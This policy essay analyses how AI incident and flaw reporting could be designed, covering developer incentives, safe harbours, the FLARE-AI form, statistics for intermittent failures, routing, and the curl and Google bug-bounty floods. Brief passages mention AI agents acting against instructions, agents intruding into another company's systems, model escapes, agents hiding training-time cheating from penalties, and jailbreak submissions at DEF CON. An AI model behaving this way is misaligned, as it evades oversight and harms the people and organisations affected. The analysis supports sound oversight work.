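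The failures known in 2026 look more like under-reporting than over-reporting. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper on AI agents that act against instructions, reports that the research organisation Transluce moved the earliest known activity of this kind back from May to March, and possibly to November 2025, earlier than any incident developers had disclosed. California's definition appears to exclude nearly all the incidents the paper covers, so much of this under-reporting was probably legal, and changing the fine would not have ended it.

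AI developers also have a reason to stay silent, because they report on themselves. Takáts's banks report on their customers, and he assumes they do so honestly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of AI insurance, describes evidence from cyber insurance that companies suppress forensic findings to avoid creating proof of their own negligence.

Suppose an event will cost the developer $2 million in lawsuits and lost customers if it becomes known by any route. Filing a report costs $2,005,000. Staying silent costs nothing if the event remains secret, but $3 million if it comes out and leads to a $1 million fine. The developer saves money by filing only if it thinks the chance of being caught and fined is above 67%. That threshold would be 0.5% if the $5,000 for the report were the only expense of filing. Raising the fine to $10 million would lower the threshold from 67% to 17%.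 For this developer, a higher fine would prompt serious reports long before it caused a flood of trivial ones.

Companies sometimes fail to report an incident because they don't know about it. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) notes that OpenAI recognised its own agents as the intruders at Hugging Face only after Hugging Face announced the breach. In Takáts's model, a bank that does not monitor receives no signal and has nothing to report, but it still has a reason to monitor because it is fined if officials find the laundering. The deadlines in the AI laws start only when a company learns of an incident, so they give developers no such reason.

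The number of companies also affects how well the bank model fits. About 335,000 institutions and other filers send bank-secrecy reports to FinCEN, while only a few companies develop frontier models. A regulator can call those few developers and ask which of last month's events worried them, so the model's assumption that a company can only flag an event as "suspicious" or send nothing doesn't hold. The model fits Article 73 of the EU AI Act much better, because the article covers many more companies. It would also fit frontier developers better if lawmakers required a separate report for every near miss.

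### Remedies

Stating clearly what companies need not report can prevent many useless reports with little downside. In 2000, FinCEN suggested that banks file a new suspicious activity report (SAR) at least every 90 days while suspicious activity continued. Over time, this suggestion came to look like a requirement to review every reported customer again. In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators clarified that banks need not do these separate reviews (FinCEN, 2025). They also said that banks need not report a transaction just because it is close to $10,000, or document each decision not to file. The last point matters because a bank may find it easier to file a report than to write a memo justifying why it didn't.

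Excluding some kinds of events from reporting loses genuine reports when people can make other events fit the exclusion. Takáts notes that launderers split large deposits to stay below the $10,000 cash threshold, which is partly why the definition of "suspicious" is vague. An AI developer could similarly describe a new kind of escape as a repeat of a known one, so it should still have to keep the logs of excluded events. Keeping logs takes much less work than writing a memo about each event, and it lets officials check later whether the developer applied the exclusion honestly.

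Because there are so few frontier developers, a regulator could tell each one every quarter which kinds of report led to action and which nobody needed, so that companies know what to stop sending. It should be careful about grading companies on whether their reports are used. Compliance Alliance's *Something Happening Here…What It Is Ain’t Exactly Clear* objects to the US proposal's emphasis on outcomes because a bank controls the quality of its report but not whether investigators use it. An AI company that expected a bad grade for unused reports might also withhold an early warning that is hard to interpret.

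Safe harbours address silence directly by protecting companies that report from some of the consequences. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites evidence that compliance can be low even when reporting is mandatory, as with adverse vaccine reactions, and suggests that reporting systems may work better with safe harbours or other incentives. In the earlier example, suppose a law kept early notices out of court, reducing the damage from filing to $200,000, while exposure after silence still cost $2 million. With a $1 million fine, the developer would then file once the chance of being caught and fined reached 7%, instead of 67%.

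Takáts proposed a fine-free period for banks that report well, to reduce their incentive to report everything. If protection instead covers each event a company reports, the company will report everything. A safe harbour for AI should therefore cover honest mistakes in a prompt notice about a specific event, but leave the developer liable for the harm itself and for anything it conceals.

The regulator can also require each company to rank its own reports. The reports Takáts describes lose their value because the bank cannot mark some as more suspicious than others. If companies could freely label each report "high" or "low" priority, a nervous company would label them all high, but it cannot rank them all first. If a developer ranks 200 events in a quarter, officials could read just 25 reports, made up of the top five and a random 20 of the other 195. However, if the developer had hidden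 one serious event near the bottom, officials would have only about a 10% chance of finding it.

Burying a serious event in a bulk filing needs its own penalty. Bulk filings already cause trouble in banking, where GAO reports that some law enforcement agencies get no useful information from currency reports that each cover many unrelated people. If burying an event saves a developer $2 million and officials have a 10% chance of finding it, the penalty has to exceed about $20 million to make burying it unprofitable. California's $1 million maximum is far too low, but the EU's maximum of 3% of turnover could be enough for a large company.

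Penalising concealment separately has a precedent. In July 2026, Swedbank agreed to pay New York's financial regulator $50 million for withholding information. Morrison Foerster notes that the penalty was for the bank's lack of candour, not its underlying anti-laundering conduct. For AI, this approach would let a regulator fine companies heavily for deliberately burying information while keeping fines for honest reporting errors low.

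The two kinds of penalty have to stay separate because punishing only what officials can easily see may encourage concealment. In Hochberg's analysis of AI agents that cheat during training, a penalty for detected cheating favours hidden over open cheating whenever the penalty an agent expects to avoid outweighs the disadvantages of hiding. Although companies are not trained agents, a developer faces a similar comparison when deciding whether to report a flaw separately or list it in row 140 of a spreadsheet.

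Proving that a company deliberately hid an event in a bulk filing would be slow. A simpler rule would treat a serious event as unreported until the company describes it separately, so including it in a bulk filing would not meet the deadline. Companies would probably respond by flagging some doubtful events as serious. Reviewing these would take officials time, but they could still use the required ranking to decide where to start.

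## Designing the report form and routing reports

Penalties and rankings can improve the reports companies send, but they don't apply to volunteers, so the quality of volunteers' reports depends much more on the form. Recipients want enough detail to test a claim without writing back, while reporters want to finish quickly and may give up if they can't.

### What existing forms ask for

While designing FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, including those of developers, security organisations and public databases. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. The forms had 4 to 20 required fields and 7 to 53 fields in total. Only three of the systems accepted anonymous reports. Eight coordinated with other organisations after receiving a report, and nine had a way of making the issue public. The table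 shows six of the 12, with FLARE-AI for comparison.

| System | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports | Coordinates with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security form on Bugcrowd | 4 | 7 | No | Yes |
| Anthropic's form on HackerOne | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | Yes | No |
| CERT Coordination Center | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS, a database of attacks on AI | 15 | 53 | No | Yes |
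| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | 18–20 | 28–45 | No | Yes |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | Yes | Yes |

A longer form doesn't necessarily collect more kinds of information. OpenAI's seven-field form covered 11 of the kinds the study looked for, while the AI Incident Database's 19-field form covered nine.

Most forms also missed details that developers need. Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people reach it through a website, a programming interface (API) or another company's product. Developers said they needed to know which of these the reporter had used, but most forms asked only for the model's name or left the rest to a free-text box. Only the CERT and Google forms asked whether the reporter had published the flaw or was about to, although recipients considered this critical for deciding what to handle first.

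### How the FLARE-AI form works

FLARE-AI starts with three yes/no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

If the reporter answers "yes" to the last question, the form stops the normal submission and directs them to the appropriate authorities, because even possessing such material as evidence may be a crime. The form uses the other two answers to sort reports into four types. A flaw that has caused harm is a security incident if an attacker could use it, and a real-world incident otherwise. A flaw that has not yet caused harm is a vulnerability if an attacker could use it, and a hazard otherwise.

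These answers also determine which questions come next. Someone who reports that a chatbot gave a wrong medicine dose doesn't have to answer questions about an attacker's methods. The six required fields are an identifier for the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kind of impact and the time. Reporters with more information can fill in up to about 30 fields, including steps to reproduce the flaw, statistics on how often it occurs and the policy it may violate. Once they name the system, the form links to that company's policies so they don't have to search for them.

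Longpre and colleagues' design is inconsistent about anonymity, since it requires the reporter's identifier but elsewhere makes contact details optional. A random code could satisfy both rules, because it would let a recipient link reports from the same person without learning their name.

FLARE-AI saves the answers as JSON-LD, a format that labels each item so that software can read it. A recipient's software can then sort the report by type or convert it into the recipient's own format without anyone retyping it. Reporters can download the file and send it themselves, or have FLARE-AI send it to recipients they choose from dozens of developers, agencies and databases.

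A correctly formatted file can still contain wrong answers. The sample report in the FLARE-AI paper describes an attack that extracted part of some OpenAI models. It lists GPT-3.5-Turbo as the affected system, but according to its description the extracted parts came from two other models, ada and babbage. It also classifies the attack as having caused real-world harm, although the reporter discovered the flaw by testing. The sample is only an illustration, and a human reader would soon notice these discrepancies, but software that routes or ranks reports by their fields would probably miss them.

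Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) announced the release of FLARE-AI in July in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. It was still a demonstration and delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. Security researchers had tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had found, which exposed confusing terms and missing options. The designers have not yet measured how the form affects the number of reports or the time reviewers spend on them.

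### Which questions are worth asking

A long form once deterred some careless senders, because few people would answer 50 questions about something they hadn't checked. A language model can now answer all 50 in seconds, so extra questions mostly deter human reporters.

Security researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted warned that too many required fields would reduce submissions. As an invented example, suppose a channel with six required questions receives 1,000 reports, of which 100 are genuine, 500 come from careless people and 400 come from software that generates them in bulk. The operator then raises the number of required questions to 20, and 30 genuine reporters and 250 careless ones give up. Reviewers have 280 fewer reports to read, or about nine for each genuine report lost. A filter that kept 90% of genuine reports and passed 10% of bad ones would save 82 readings for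 each genuine report lost.

The best questions are easy for an honest reporter to answer and hard for anyone else to fake. For example, a form can ask for the session identifier, the code that a developer's servers assign to a conversation. The developer can use it to find the conversation in its logs and check whether its model produced the output, so an invented transcript fails immediately. Several developers wanted an easier way to collect this than a text box, such as an automatically generated link. A report button inside a chatbot could also attach the model version and the time. An independent form like FLARE-AI has no access to the conversation, so the reporter has to copy these details into it.

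Session identifiers are useless if the developer has deleted the logs or the reporter ran an open model on a private computer. A real session can also show a trivial failure, so someone still has to judge how serious the failure is.

Other questions mainly produce guesses. Academic researchers told the designers that an outsider usually can't know whether training data or hidden instructions caused a flaw in a closed system, and suggested making the question about cause optional. The form now has an "unknown" option for the model, because someone who doesn't know which model a product uses would otherwise have to guess, and the report might go to the wrong company.

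### The minimum for a valid report

Pharmacovigilance requires far fewer details. A valid report of a suspected side effect needs only an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected medicine and a suspected reaction. ICH's *Post-approval safety data*, a guideline from the international body that harmonises drug regulation, includes minimum criteria like these.

A patient or reporter can be "identifiable" from very little information. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, a patient's initials, age or sex can be enough, as can a reporter's initials, address or qualifications. A valid report could therefore be as brief as "a pharmacist reports that a 54-year-old developed a rash after taking this drug", since the criteria establish only that there is a case to record.

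Stricter requirements can exclude reports of real problems. In comments on European guidance, the drug industry association EFPIA (2016) objected that the criteria for a valid patient and reporter had become "very stringent" and would make more cases invalid. Companies have an interest in simpler rules, but the objection is reasonable, since a patient whose age is missing from a report may still have had a real reaction.

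AI reports could have four similar essentials:

| Drug report | Proposed AI equivalent | Can an anonymous reporter supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable patient | A specific event, such as a conversation, a test run or harm to a person, with an approximate time | Usually, but a session identifier may reveal the reporter's account |
| Identifiable reporter | A way to reply to the reporter | Yes, through a private mailbox, but not a verifiable name |
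| Suspected medicine | The AI system, with its version and access route if known | Yes |
| Suspected reaction | What the system did, and which policy or reasonable expectation this broke | Yes |

Anonymous reporters can't offer an employer, a qualification or a track record as a reason to believe them. Some must also leave out details of the event that could identify them. For example, few people may be present at an AI company's internal test, so a report that gives the exact time could reveal which employee wrote it.

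Requiring reporters to give their names would lose some warnings from insiders, and it would stop little spam because senders can invent names. Being able to reply to reporters is more useful than having their names. Longpre and Appel recommend an interface that lets people report anonymously and stay in touch while the provider reproduces and fixes the flaw. They note that an ordinary company email address doesn't support this. A random case number and a web mailbox would be enough to do so.

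If a report lacks an essential detail, the recipient can ask for it and set the report aside in the meantime. The recipient should not delete the report, because a later report may supply the missing detail. Under European drug-safety guidance, companies should similarly follow up on incomplete reports and keep them on record.

An AI report with only these essentials should be recorded, but it doesn't justify hours of a reviewer's time. Drug regulators can accept reports with very little detail because they mostly study them in bulk. AI developers usually have to reproduce a flaw before they can fix it, which takes more evidence.

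### Evidence for flaws that appear only sometimes

When the same prompt can produce different outputs, a reviewer needs to know exactly what the reporter did and how often it failed. A report that another person can test contains:

- the exact model and version, the access route, and the date and time
- the full prompts, including earlier messages, attached files and any system instructions the reporter wrote
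- any settings the reporter controlled, such as temperature, and any tools the model could use
- the number of prompts tried and the number of runs of each
- every output, including the harmless ones
- the rule for deciding which outputs count as failures

Suppose a reporter runs one prompt 100 times, and six of the outputs break the developer's policy. The observed failure rate is 6%, but another 100 runs could easily produce three failures or ten. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the underlying rate. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of runs and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, its ends are:

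(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.06 and *n* = 100, the interval runs from about 2.8% to 12.5%. If many people repeated the experiment, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. Simpler formulas work badly when failures are rare, and some give a zero-width interval when there are none.

A developer can calculate the same interval for a replay. Twenty clean runs give a range of 0% to 16%, which includes the reporter's whole range, so they are no reason to reject the report. Replays with more runs are more conclusive, and automation can keep the effort low.

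Reviewers need all the outputs because they may disagree with the reporter about what counts as a failure. If a reviewer accepts only three of the six reported failures, the interval falls to between 1.0% and 8.5%. The reviewer can work this out in minutes from the full set of outputs, but would otherwise have to repeat the experiment.

A single selected failure proves much less, because readers can't tell how many attempts it took to find. If a model fails on one run in 1,000, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure.

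Selection can also distort a report that includes statistics. Suppose someone tries 200 prompts, runs each ten times and reports only the prompt that failed most often. Even if every prompt really fails 5% of the time, there is a 90% chance that at least one will fail three or more times out of ten. The reporter could then honestly claim a failure rate of 30% for that prompt, six times the true figure. To avoid this, the reporter should run the chosen prompt again and count only the new runs.

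Running a single prompt 100 times shows how reliably that prompt fails, but not how often ordinary users will encounter the problem. Longpre and Appel want reporters to state the frequency across relevant prompts, which requires a varied sample. For a flaw in medical advice, a reporter might write 100 different questions about doses before looking at any answers, then run each once. Repeated runs of one prompt matter more for a vulnerability, because an attacker needs only one prompt that works reliably, while a varied sample is more informative about everyday harm.

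Requiring every reporter to submit 100 runs would cause valid reports to be rejected. If a model gives working instructions for a nerve agent once, the developer needs to know even if the model refuses the next 99 times. If an AI agent has deleted another company's database, no one should ask it to do so again to measure how often it happens. Logs of what the agent did are better evidence of a past incident than a repeat.

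Many users also can't afford repeated tests, or may not be allowed to run them. Longpre and Appel point out that providers' terms may prohibit "automatic data collection", which could cover a script that sends the same prompt 100 times. They want providers to promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow published rules of engagement. A provider that demands statistics as evidence without making this promise is asking reporters to risk legal action.

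### Sending one report to many developers

Flaws often transfer between models, so a good report may matter to a dozen companies. Zhu and colleagues estimate that filling in forms to notify each company separately could take a day or more. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a paper by Longpre and 33 others, proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center. The idea extends an argument by Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, that AI needs its own version of the coordinated disclosure used for software vulnerabilities. As Longpre and Appel describe it, the Center would receive standard flaw reports and send them to everyone who might have to act, including suppliers of training data, model developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies. For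 sensitive flaws, it would decide how long to wait before telling the public and help handle developers' requests for more time. Stanford HAI says the Center would also serve as a public record of known flaws and what developers have done about them.

FLARE-AI routes reports without a central office. Its last step pre-selects developers, coordinators and databases based on what the report describes, and the reporter can change the list. This saves honest reporters a lot of work, but it also lets a careless reporter waste many people's time at once. If 12 developers each spend half an hour on a worthless report, they lose six hours of expert time, even though sending it to all of them took no more work than sending it to one. In *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026), Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, warns that schemes like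 FLARE-AI have to manage a flood of reports, many of which may not be serious.

One solution is to have a central reviewer read each report before forwarding it. Suppose 1,000 reports arrive, 50 of them genuine, and each report concerns 12 developers. The central reviewer forwards 90% of the genuine reports and 10% of the bad ones. The last row of the table shows what happens if one developer also reviews each report with the same accuracy, and either reviewer can have it forwarded to the other 11 developers.

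| Routing | Total readings | Genuine reports that reach no further developers |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to all 12 developers | 12,000 | 0 |
| Central reviewer first | 2,680 | 5 |
| Central reviewer and one developer first | 4,530 | 0.5 on average |

The central reviewer saves more than three-quarters of the readings, but each genuine report it wrongly rejects hides a flaw from all 12 companies. Letting one developer read each report as well prevents most of these losses and still saves over 60% of the readings. The second reader will help less in practice, because two reviewers tend to miss the same badly written reports. A developer may also have little reason to pass on a flaw that embarrasses it, so the central reviewer should be able to forward a report without the developer's agreement.

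Part of this arrangement already exists. FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, the CERT Coordination Center's platform for handling software vulnerabilities. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the center's experts review each FLARE-AI report and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also check whether other products share the weakness and issue a CVE identifier. A reporter who has tested only one model but suspects that a flaw is widespread can therefore leave the wider checks to them.

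Some reports are too urgent to wait for review, however. If attackers are already using a flaw, the central office should forward the report immediately and label it unverified. It would need to limit the use of this route, because every sender has a reason to call a report urgent.

Access controls could also limit who sends reports. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that people could abuse the sending mechanism "without proper access controls". By default, FLARE-AI doesn't require reporters to identify themselves and stores no reports on its servers. This protects anonymous reporters and gives attackers no central collection of unfixed flaws to steal, but it also means FLARE-AI can't detect when one person has sent 500 reports. The planned connections to recipients use OAuth 2.0, a standard way of authorising software. This can show a developer that a file came through FLARE-AI, but not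 who wrote it or whether its contents are true.

The best place for a limit is the step where FLARE-AI sends the report. Anyone could still document a flaw anonymously, because writing and downloading a report would not require an account. By default, FLARE-AI would send each report to one developer and one coordinator. To add another developer, the reporter would have to attach at least one output from that company's system or wait for the coordinator to confirm the flaw. A determined spammer could still invent outputs, or download the report and email it to everyone, but a careless sender could no longer reach 12 companies by accepting a pre-selected list.

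Routing should also depend on the kind of flaw. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, says in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* that it generally tells developers about a security vulnerability before disclosing it publicly. The policy counts a problem as a security vulnerability only if it is reproducible, widely agreed to be undesirable, useful to malicious actors in the near term and fixable with a specific technical change. It puts most problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category, "behavioral flaws". A report that a chatbot flatters its users, for example, gives attackers little to exploit, so it could go into a public database without first going to security teams at a dozen companies.

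In July 2026, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, including those that AI models find. Officials said there were so many AI-generated findings that they needed shared review before anyone disclosed or patched them, according to The National CIO Review's *White House Launches ‘Gold Eagle’ to Coordinate AI Cybersecurity Defenses*. The initiative had already begun to receive and prioritise vulnerabilities. However, Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) notes that the announcement did not specify which companies would take part, how long findings would stay among them, or whether they could warn their customers.

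The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) support voluntary reporting of flaws in AI systems and set up a national database of them. It calls for criteria on which reports the database should consider, so reports would be screened before publication, but it provides no money for reviewers. At half an hour per report, 1,000 reports a month would occupy about three full-time reviewers, and NIST already has a backlog in its National Vulnerability Database. The bill would let NIST hand the AI flaw database to a university or research institute, which would need just as many reviewers.

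## Paying, ranking and charging reporters

Recipients can also influence what people send by paying for good reports, charging for bad ones, or giving more access to people with a good record. The maintainers of curl, an open-source tool for transferring data, have tried several such measures and written about the results in unusual detail.

### Why curl stopped paying

curl's bug bounty began in 2019. It paid $500 for a low-severity vulnerability and up to $10,000 for a critical one, according to Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, an account of a talk by Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer. By September 2025, the programme had received almost 600 reports, and three or four more were arriving each week. As Stenberg (2025) explained in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, a team of seven maintainers assessed them. Someone usually replied within an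 hour, but deciding whether a claim was true could take several people anything from hours to days.

About one report in six used to describe a real vulnerability. By early 2026, Stenberg put the figure at one in 20 or 30. Some of the bad reports were hard to dismiss. In May 2025, someone reported an attack on curl's handling of HTTP/3, a web protocol, with a demonstration and debugging output. The output was fake, and the report named a function that did not exist in curl. Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on it.

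The maintainers first tried measures that left the bounty in place. They asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. They banned offenders, who could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked to some degree. Because people labelled every report critical, Stenberg suspected they were hoping for the $10,000 reward. The project ended the bounty at the end of January 2026.

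It is hard to tell what ending the bounty achieved, because the maintainers moved from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time. On 4 February, Stenberg wrote that ending it might not make much difference. Three weeks later, he reported in *curl security moves again* (Stenberg, 2026) that the flood had "dried out substantially", but wondered whether the senders just hadn't found the new address yet. GitHub's reporting system lacked features the team needed, so curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without paying for reports. Reports then arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, and the share confirmed recovered to 15% or 16% (Stenberg, 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*).

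Ending payment could explain the better reports, but not the large increase in their number. According to etn.se's *New problem*, Stenberg credits the change in quality mostly to better AI tools and says HackerOne did almost nothing new. When he asked other maintainers on social media, people from 27 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, confirmed the same trend. The poll was informal, and maintainers who hadn't noticed a change had less reason to answer. Still, at Stenberg's talk, someone from a project that had never offered a bounty described a 600% increase in reports. curl's recovery is therefore weak evidence that unpaid channels receive better reports.

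### Too many accurate reports

Reports to curl kept increasing, and by May 2026 the project was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, as Stenberg (2026) wrote in *The pressure*. On one Thursday that month, the team received 18 reports within 24 hours, which Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026* compared to two months' worth in 2024.

Better reports meant more work for the team. In late 2025, it received about 15 reports a month and confirmed fewer than 5% of them, which would have been less than one real vulnerability a month. In spring 2026, it received more than 30 a month and confirmed 15%, or about five vulnerabilities. The team had twice as much to read but roughly six times as much to fix. For each confirmed vulnerability, someone has to write a patch, find which version introduced the mistake and publish an advisory. Stenberg was spending almost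 all his days on this, and he worried about his teammates' health as well as his own.

Many other reports also describe real faults. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl received in 2026 turned out to be "just a bug", a fault with no security consequences. Together with the 15% that were vulnerabilities, nearly three in five reports gave the maintainers something to fix, so the problem had changed from bad reports to too many accurate ones.

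However, few of the accurate reports were important. Every vulnerability that curl's maintainers had confirmed in the few years before May 2026 was of low or medium severity. Many recent ones require combinations of options that no real application would use. The maintainers considered dismissing all low-severity reports, but if they refused to issue a CVE identifier, another organisation could issue one through the CVE programme's appeals process.

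Ignoring AI-assisted reports would have meant dismissing a report of a serious flaw. In September 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a flaw that could let a malicious server run code on a user's machine. Tong had used the company's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source software for vulnerabilities. An attack would have needed several unlikely conditions, but the software's maintainers rated the flaw as high severity, which they had done only twice since 2021, and brought their next release forward by two weeks.

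In November, the same service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. The maintainers confirmed five and classified 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one got the problem backwards, so its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The other 41 identified real problems, but most were so trivial that Stenberg suggested curl might reconsider taking part.

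### Closing the channel for a month

In July 2026, the curl team stopped accepting vulnerability reports. At the May rate, it would have received more than 30 reports that month, including about five real vulnerabilities. The maintainers expected many of these to arrive when they reopened in August, but received only seven reports in the first week and confirmed one of them, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*.

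Seven reports a week was close to the normal rate, so most people who found something in July apparently did not save it for the reopening. They may have reported it later or given up, and others may never have looked. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He did not yet know whether attackers had benefited, but said he would be surprised if they had.

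Leaving reports unread for a month was less risky for curl than it would be for many AI developers. Severe flaws in curl are rare, and paying customers could still get support during the break. The rules for organisations that issue CVE identifiers require a response to some critical vulnerabilities within 72 hours, but no such case came up. A developer whose chatbot is harming people now can't safely wait that long to read reports.

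The relief ended in late October, when about ten reports a day arrived for several days and the team decided to handle minor vulnerabilities in public. Since 26 October, reporters have had to file low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities publicly on GitHub, while high and critical reports stay private on HackerOne. As Stenberg (2026) explained in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, each report takes as much work as before, but outsiders can now help with it. Attackers also get slightly longer to exploit a minor flaw before users receive the fix. Reporters who are unsure how serious a flaw is can still send it privately, which reduces the risk of making a dangerous one public.

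### Google's partial pause

Google's open-source bounty programme, launched in 2022, pays people who report flaws in software such as the Go programming language. In March 2026, the company warned of a "massive surge in AI-generated reports". Some contained invented explanations of how to trigger a vulnerability, while others identified real mistakes in code that never runs. According to *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026), Google responded by demanding stronger proof for some reports and ending rewards for some less important vulnerabilities.

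Those changes were not enough. On 1 October, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities, which are flaws in the open-source software itself, through this programme. It blamed a significant rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", as Markovic (2026) reported in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. The pause has several exceptions:

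- Google will still process reports that people submitted before 1 October.
- The programme remains open to reports about the software's supply chain.
- A separate Google Cloud bounty may accept vulnerabilities in some repositories that affect Cloud products.

Google directs other researchers to its remaining bounties or to its Patch Rewards Program, which pays for security improvements to its open-source projects. It has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

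curl's maintainers were receiving mostly accurate reports that same autumn. Payment may account for some of the difference, because people could still hope to earn money from a doubtful report to Google. The two organisations may also count differently. curl's maintainers would call a real mistake in unreachable code "just a bug", while Google might well call the report invalid. Nobody has compared paid and unpaid channels for the same software over the same period, which would help to separate these explanations.

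Paying for patches moves some of the work to the reporter, but it deters people who can find a flaw and don't know how to fix it. Google is making a smaller change to its Chrome bounty by favoring short reports that contain little more than a way to reproduce the bug. It has lowered some individual payments but expects to pay more in total in 2026 than the record $17.1 million it paid in 2025, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*.

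### Small and large awards at DEF CON

The closest trial with an AI model is the DEF CON contest of August 2024, which produced 200 flaw reports on OLMo in two days. The organisers paid $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool. Judges considered whether each flaw was important, supported by the evidence, and contrary to the model's published description.

McGregor and colleagues describe a layered review in which judges fully reviewed only the reports that passed quick initial checks. The judges returned most reports at this first stage with a standard reply, most often because the report showed only a single example of a known failure. Reports that got further received more specific criticism. Spot checks also found several reports whose arguments did not match their own data, and the organisers said that in a commercial programme they would block the people who sent them.

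Participants often revised their reports after a rejection. They could talk to the judges, and volunteers helped them improve their submissions. The organisers doubt that the event would have succeeded without this help, which would be expensive to provide to thousands of people online.

One security engineer's experience shows why the judges wanted small awards. He began by submitting single prompts that got past OLMo's safeguards and became frustrated when the judges rejected them, but he benefited when they introduced a $50 award during the first day. The judges stopped paying it for jailbreaks that evening to stop mass production. This frustrated him again, but after several discussions he produced systematic demonstrations and won two $500 awards. He also received $1,000 for the best body of work. He earned $2,350 in total, and the remaining $350 equals seven of the small awards.

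McGregor and colleagues believe one participant would not have persisted without both the early $50 payments and the later, higher standard. Their impression of one person is far from proof that small awards train better reporters, but it suggests a compromise of paying each person for a few single-prompt findings and then requiring something more systematic. With a limit of three such findings at $50 each, an account could earn no more than $150 by mass-producing them.

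### When a doubtful report is worth sending

The appeal of mass production depends on four quantities. Let *B* be the reward, *c* the cost of preparing a report, *d* a deposit that the recipient refunds only if it accepts the report, and *p* the probability of acceptance. The sender receives *B* with probability *p*, always spends *c*, and loses *d* with probability 1 − *p*. On average, submitting is profitable when

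*pB* − *c* − (1 − *p*)*d* > 0, or *p* > (*c* + *d*)/(*B* + *d*).

Suppose the reward is $500 and an AI tool can prepare a report for $1. Without a deposit, a report is worth sending if it has more than a 0.2% chance of acceptance, so a sender can profit even if the recipient rejects 99 out of 100. A $50 deposit raises the threshold to 9.3%. The table shows how the threshold changes with the reward if each report still costs $1 to prepare.

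| Reward | No deposit | $10 deposit | $50 deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 2% | 18% | 51% |
| $500 | 0.2% | 2.2% | 9.3% |
| $10,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| $25,000 | 0.004% | 0.04% | 0.2% |

A deposit has to grow with the reward. With a top prize of $25,000 and a $50 deposit, the threshold is 0.2%, the same as for a $500 reward with no deposit. Raising the threshold back to 9.3% would take a deposit of about $2,550, which few honest strangers would risk.

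The formula also suggests that a deposit would have worked better for curl in 2025 than in 2026. With a $500 reward and a $50 deposit, senders would have lost money on the average report when fewer than 5% were valid, but would earn about $31 per report if 15% were valid. They would then have no financial reason to stop, and the maintainers would still have too many vulnerabilities to fix.

Senders also act on how likely they think a finding is to be real, and they may be wrong. Stenberg said many people sincerely trust ChatGPT to find a real vulnerability whenever they ask. Someone who is 90% sure of a false finding will gladly pay a $50 deposit. After losing it, that person might check their next finding before sending it, but reviewers still have to read the first report.

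Ending payment doesn't reduce *B* to zero either. A published vulnerability can help a student find a job or a company advertise its scanner. If that recognition is worth $50 and a report costs $1, the threshold is 2%. If better tools reduce the cost to ten cents, the threshold falls to 0.2%, the same as for a $500 bounty with $1 reports. This may be one reason unpaid channels also attract floods.

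### Which honest reporters a deposit deters

A researcher who is 60% sure of a flaw and needs $100 worth of time to write it up would gain $200 on average if the reward is $500. A $50 deposit, lost if they are wrong, would lower that to $180. A professional who can spare the money will probably still report. Someone who can't afford to lose $50, or has no way to pay online, may not. An insider who wants to stay anonymous also has to worry that the payment will reveal their identity.

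A deposit is particularly unsuitable for a channel that pays nothing. A volunteer who is 60% sure of a flaw would lose $20 on average by reporting it. Refunding the deposit for every report made in good faith would protect this person, but reviewers would then have to judge the sender's honesty as well as the flaw. Recipients also gain from rejecting reports if they keep the deposits, so forfeited deposits should go to someone else, such as a charity.

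A reader of Brockmeier's account proposed charging $10 for each report and paying $20 for each one accepted. If preparation costs $1 and the $20 includes a refund of the fee, a report needs more than a 55% chance of acceptance to be worth sending. This would stop most speculative reports, but a researcher with a 50% chance of having found a critical vulnerability would expect to lose money by reporting it.

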